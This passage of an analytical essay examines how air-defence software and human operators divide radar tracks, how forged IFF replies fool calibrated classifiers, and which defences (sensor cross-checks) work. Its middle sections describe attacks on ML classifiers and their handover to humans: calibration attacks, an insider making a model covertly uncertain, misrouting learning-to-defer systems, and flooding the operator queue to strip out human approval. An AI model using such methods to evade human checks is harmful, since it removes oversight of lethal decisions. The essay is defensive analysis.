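The policy depends on calibrated ratings. Agarwal and colleagues note that a designer can recalibrate the software when the data change, but they are referring to slow changes, and a forger can change the data overnight.

Suppose engineers calibrated a classifier when one enemy in 1,000 forged a friendly reply. After a valid reply, it correctly rates a track 99.99 percent likely to be a friend. If one enemy in five then starts forging replies, the true probability drops to 97.8 percent, but the classifier still gives 99.99 percent. It therefore underestimates the chance of an enemy by a factor of nearly 200.

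If the software hands over only tracks without a valid reply, it divides 1,000 tracks like this:

| Track | Number | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Friend with a valid reply | 882 | Software |
| Enemy with a forged reply | 20 | Software |
| Friend without a valid reply | 18 | Operator |
| Enemy without a valid reply | 80 | Operator |

None of the 98 tracks the operator examines is forged. A more skilled operator would not help, because the tracks that need a second opinion never reach the operator.

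In *Robustness Meets Uncertainty*, Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt (2026) found a related weakness in image classifiers when they compared methods of hardening them against tiny, deliberate changes to an image. Several methods made the classifiers harder to fool but worse at ranking their own uncertainty, so the remaining mistakes could pass a confidence check. Their own training method did better on both measures. A similar method might help a classifier that reads radar images, but it could not expose a reply sent from captured equipment with the current key, because that reply is identical to a genuine one.

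Attackers can also target the handover to the operator. *Calibration Attacks* (2024) shows that an attacker can raise or lower a classifier's confidence without changing its label. Raising it would keep a wrong label away from the operator, and lowering it would send the operator cases that the software had right. The attacker may be an insider, since *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) found that an organisation running a model can covertly make it uncertain about chosen groups while its overall performance stays strong.

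In *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer* (2025), Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues attacked a program that sends each picture either to a classifier or to one of three simulated experts. They altered the pictures to mislead only this program, leaving the classifier's and experts' answers unchanged. Accuracy fell from 72.8 to 17.2 percent because the program sent pictures to the wrong one. A hardened version kept 49.8 percent accuracy under the same attack, but scored only 67.0 percent on unaltered pictures. Because the experiment used simulated experts and small image changes, we can infer little about radar from the size of the drop. It does show that a system can fail badly when it assigns decisions wrongly, even if its classifier and experts are as competent as before.

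### Using disagreement between sensors instead

Forgers control the signals they send, but usually not the defender's radar. The software could therefore hand a track to a human operator whenever independent sources contradict each other, even if the classifier's confidence is high. This check could have flagged the mistaken reports aboard USS Vincennes that the airliner was descending.

In the example with 1,000 tracks, suppose a separate source, such as a current list of friendly flights, contradicts 80 percent of forged replies and 2 percent of genuine ones. The operator would then receive 16 of the 20 forgeries, along with about 18 genuine friends. That adds 34 tracks to the 98 the operator already had. Nearly half of the added tracks are enemies, a higher share than for most of the alerts in earlier examples.

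*Security by Design Issues in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) ranks cross-checking sensors among the best defences against false readings, though not a foolproof one, because an attacker must often deceive several sensors at once. In *SpoofTrackBench*, Le and Le (2025) propose such a check for tracking drones, which combines radar, ADS-B and a detector of mobile-phone signals and warns the user when the radar and the broadcasts do not match. Their benchmark measures how far simulated spoofing pulls tracking programs off course, not whether a warning improves anyone's decision.

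*Sensor-Driven Mission Synthesis for UAV/UGV Swarms* describes a more cautious way to handle conflicts. If a camera's confirmation arrives after the radar and radio evidence has expired, the system does not confirm a threat. If sensors support different interpretations, it keeps the conflict visible so that a supervisor can inspect it or wait for more evidence. This suits missions that can wait, but waiting may let an incoming missile through.

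The sources also have to disagree about something relevant to identity. If an enemy fighter forges a friendly reply but reports its true position, the radar position will match the reported one. Detecting the forgery requires a source that helps identify the aircraft, such as the flight list or the radar pattern of its engine.

*Trust-Aware Sequential Decision Making and Rollout Planning for Resilient Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) points out that an attacker who knows about the monitoring can keep a position error small enough to look normal and still influence how robots divide their tasks. If the trigger is a difference of more than 500 metres, a forger can shift a position by 400 metres without setting it off. The threshold limits the damage, but a 400-metre error could still put a friendly aircraft on the wrong side of a firing boundary.

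Sensors can also disagree when no signal is forged. If two sensors are each wrong on 1 percent of ordinary tracks, at least one of them will be wrong on about 2 percent. With three sensors, this rises to about 3 percent. Extra sensors make forgery harder but give the operator more false alerts to resolve.

A handover can go badly even when the alert is correct. On Air France flight 447 in 2009, ice caused inconsistent speed readings and the autopilot shut off. The system had detected a real disagreement, but the crew who took over faced a flurry of warnings and stalled the aircraft. Kahn and colleagues blame both human error and a design that made the situation very hard to understand. Along with an alarm, an operator who takes over a disputed track needs to see which sources conflict and what each one reports.

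### When an attacker provokes the disagreement

An attacker who cannot fool every sensor may settle for making them disagree. If someone broadcasts 20 aircraft that do not exist and an operator needs 30 seconds to check each one, checking them all takes 10 minutes. A missile next in the queue, flying at 500 knots, would cover 83 nautical miles before the operator got to it.

Where radar coverage is good, software can set most of these broadcasts aside, because a broadcast with no radar echo usually means there is no target. It can put a real echo with a disputed label at the top of the queue. The attacker then has to create false echoes as well, or send false labels for real aircraft, and both are harder than broadcasting signals for aircraft that don't exist. Setting these broadcasts aside would be riskier at low altitude or behind hills, where radar may miss a real aircraft.

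*Assured autonomy* (2025) treats the handover rule as something to optimise within limits on workload and delay. In air defence, that includes deciding what the software does when the operators' queue is full. An attacker can flood the queue to remove the human check if the software then fires without approval, or to gain time if it holds fire.

### The case for giving software priority

Speed is the best argument for software, but it applies only to very fast targets. Kahn and colleagues cite Army guidance from 2002 that made automatic engagement Patriot's default because ballistic missiles leave so little time. If an operator has only a few seconds to approve an engagement, requiring approval may delay it without adding any judgement.

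Software also copes better with saturation, when many threats arrive together. If 30 drones and missiles approach at once and an operator needs 15 seconds for each, judging them all takes seven and a half minutes. But an attacker can fake a mass raid. If defenders switch to automatic fire whenever they are overloaded, false tracks could trigger the switch, and the software could then fire at the defenders' own aircraft. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026) raises the same concern about robots that take over from an impaired human controller. It argues that an attacker should not be able to trigger the transfer to remove the human from control, and that the human must be able to take control back.

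Software's other advantage is that it does not tire, so it is as accurate in the sixth hour of a watch as in the first. But a forgery that deceives one copy of a classifier will probably deceive the copy on every other ship, whereas tired operators are less likely to all make the same mistake at the same moment. Automation may also erode the skills of the people who are supposed to catch its errors. After the loss of Air France flight 447, critics worried that pilots had become too dependent on automated systems to fly well without them.

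### The case for giving operators priority

Operators may know things that nobody has entered into the software. A controller might mention by voice that an aircraft has lost its transponder, or a colleague might remember that a patrol is returning late, and either fact can make it clear that an apparent threat is friendly.

Some of this context could become data, such as a list of aircraft still in the air. Context can also mislead people, as the warnings of an attack did on Vincennes. Operators also do not always use the freedom the rule gives them. Under a 1991 Navy training manual quoted by Kahn and colleagues, Aegis crews were to assume that a contact was an enemy if time was short and it had not given the correct IFF reply. An officer who follows that instruction is applying a fixed rule, as a computer would, but more slowly.

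The possibility of new kinds of forgery is a stronger reason to prefer human operators. A learned classifier may do worse against a forgery unlike any in its training data, as the ADS-B detector did when a simulated aircraft stopped in mid-air. An operator can ask why a supposed friend is coming from an enemy airfield, even if no one has seen that trick before.

But the operator can ask that question only if something looks wrong. A forgery that matches the flight plan, the route and the expected reply gives a person no more reason for suspicion than it gives a program. Suspecting anything unusual is also dangerous, because legitimate aircraft behave unusually in emergencies. A damaged friendly jet with a dead transponder, flying home off its planned route, can look like an attacker. To tell them apart, the operator needs time and a source of information that neither the damage nor a forger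 has affected.
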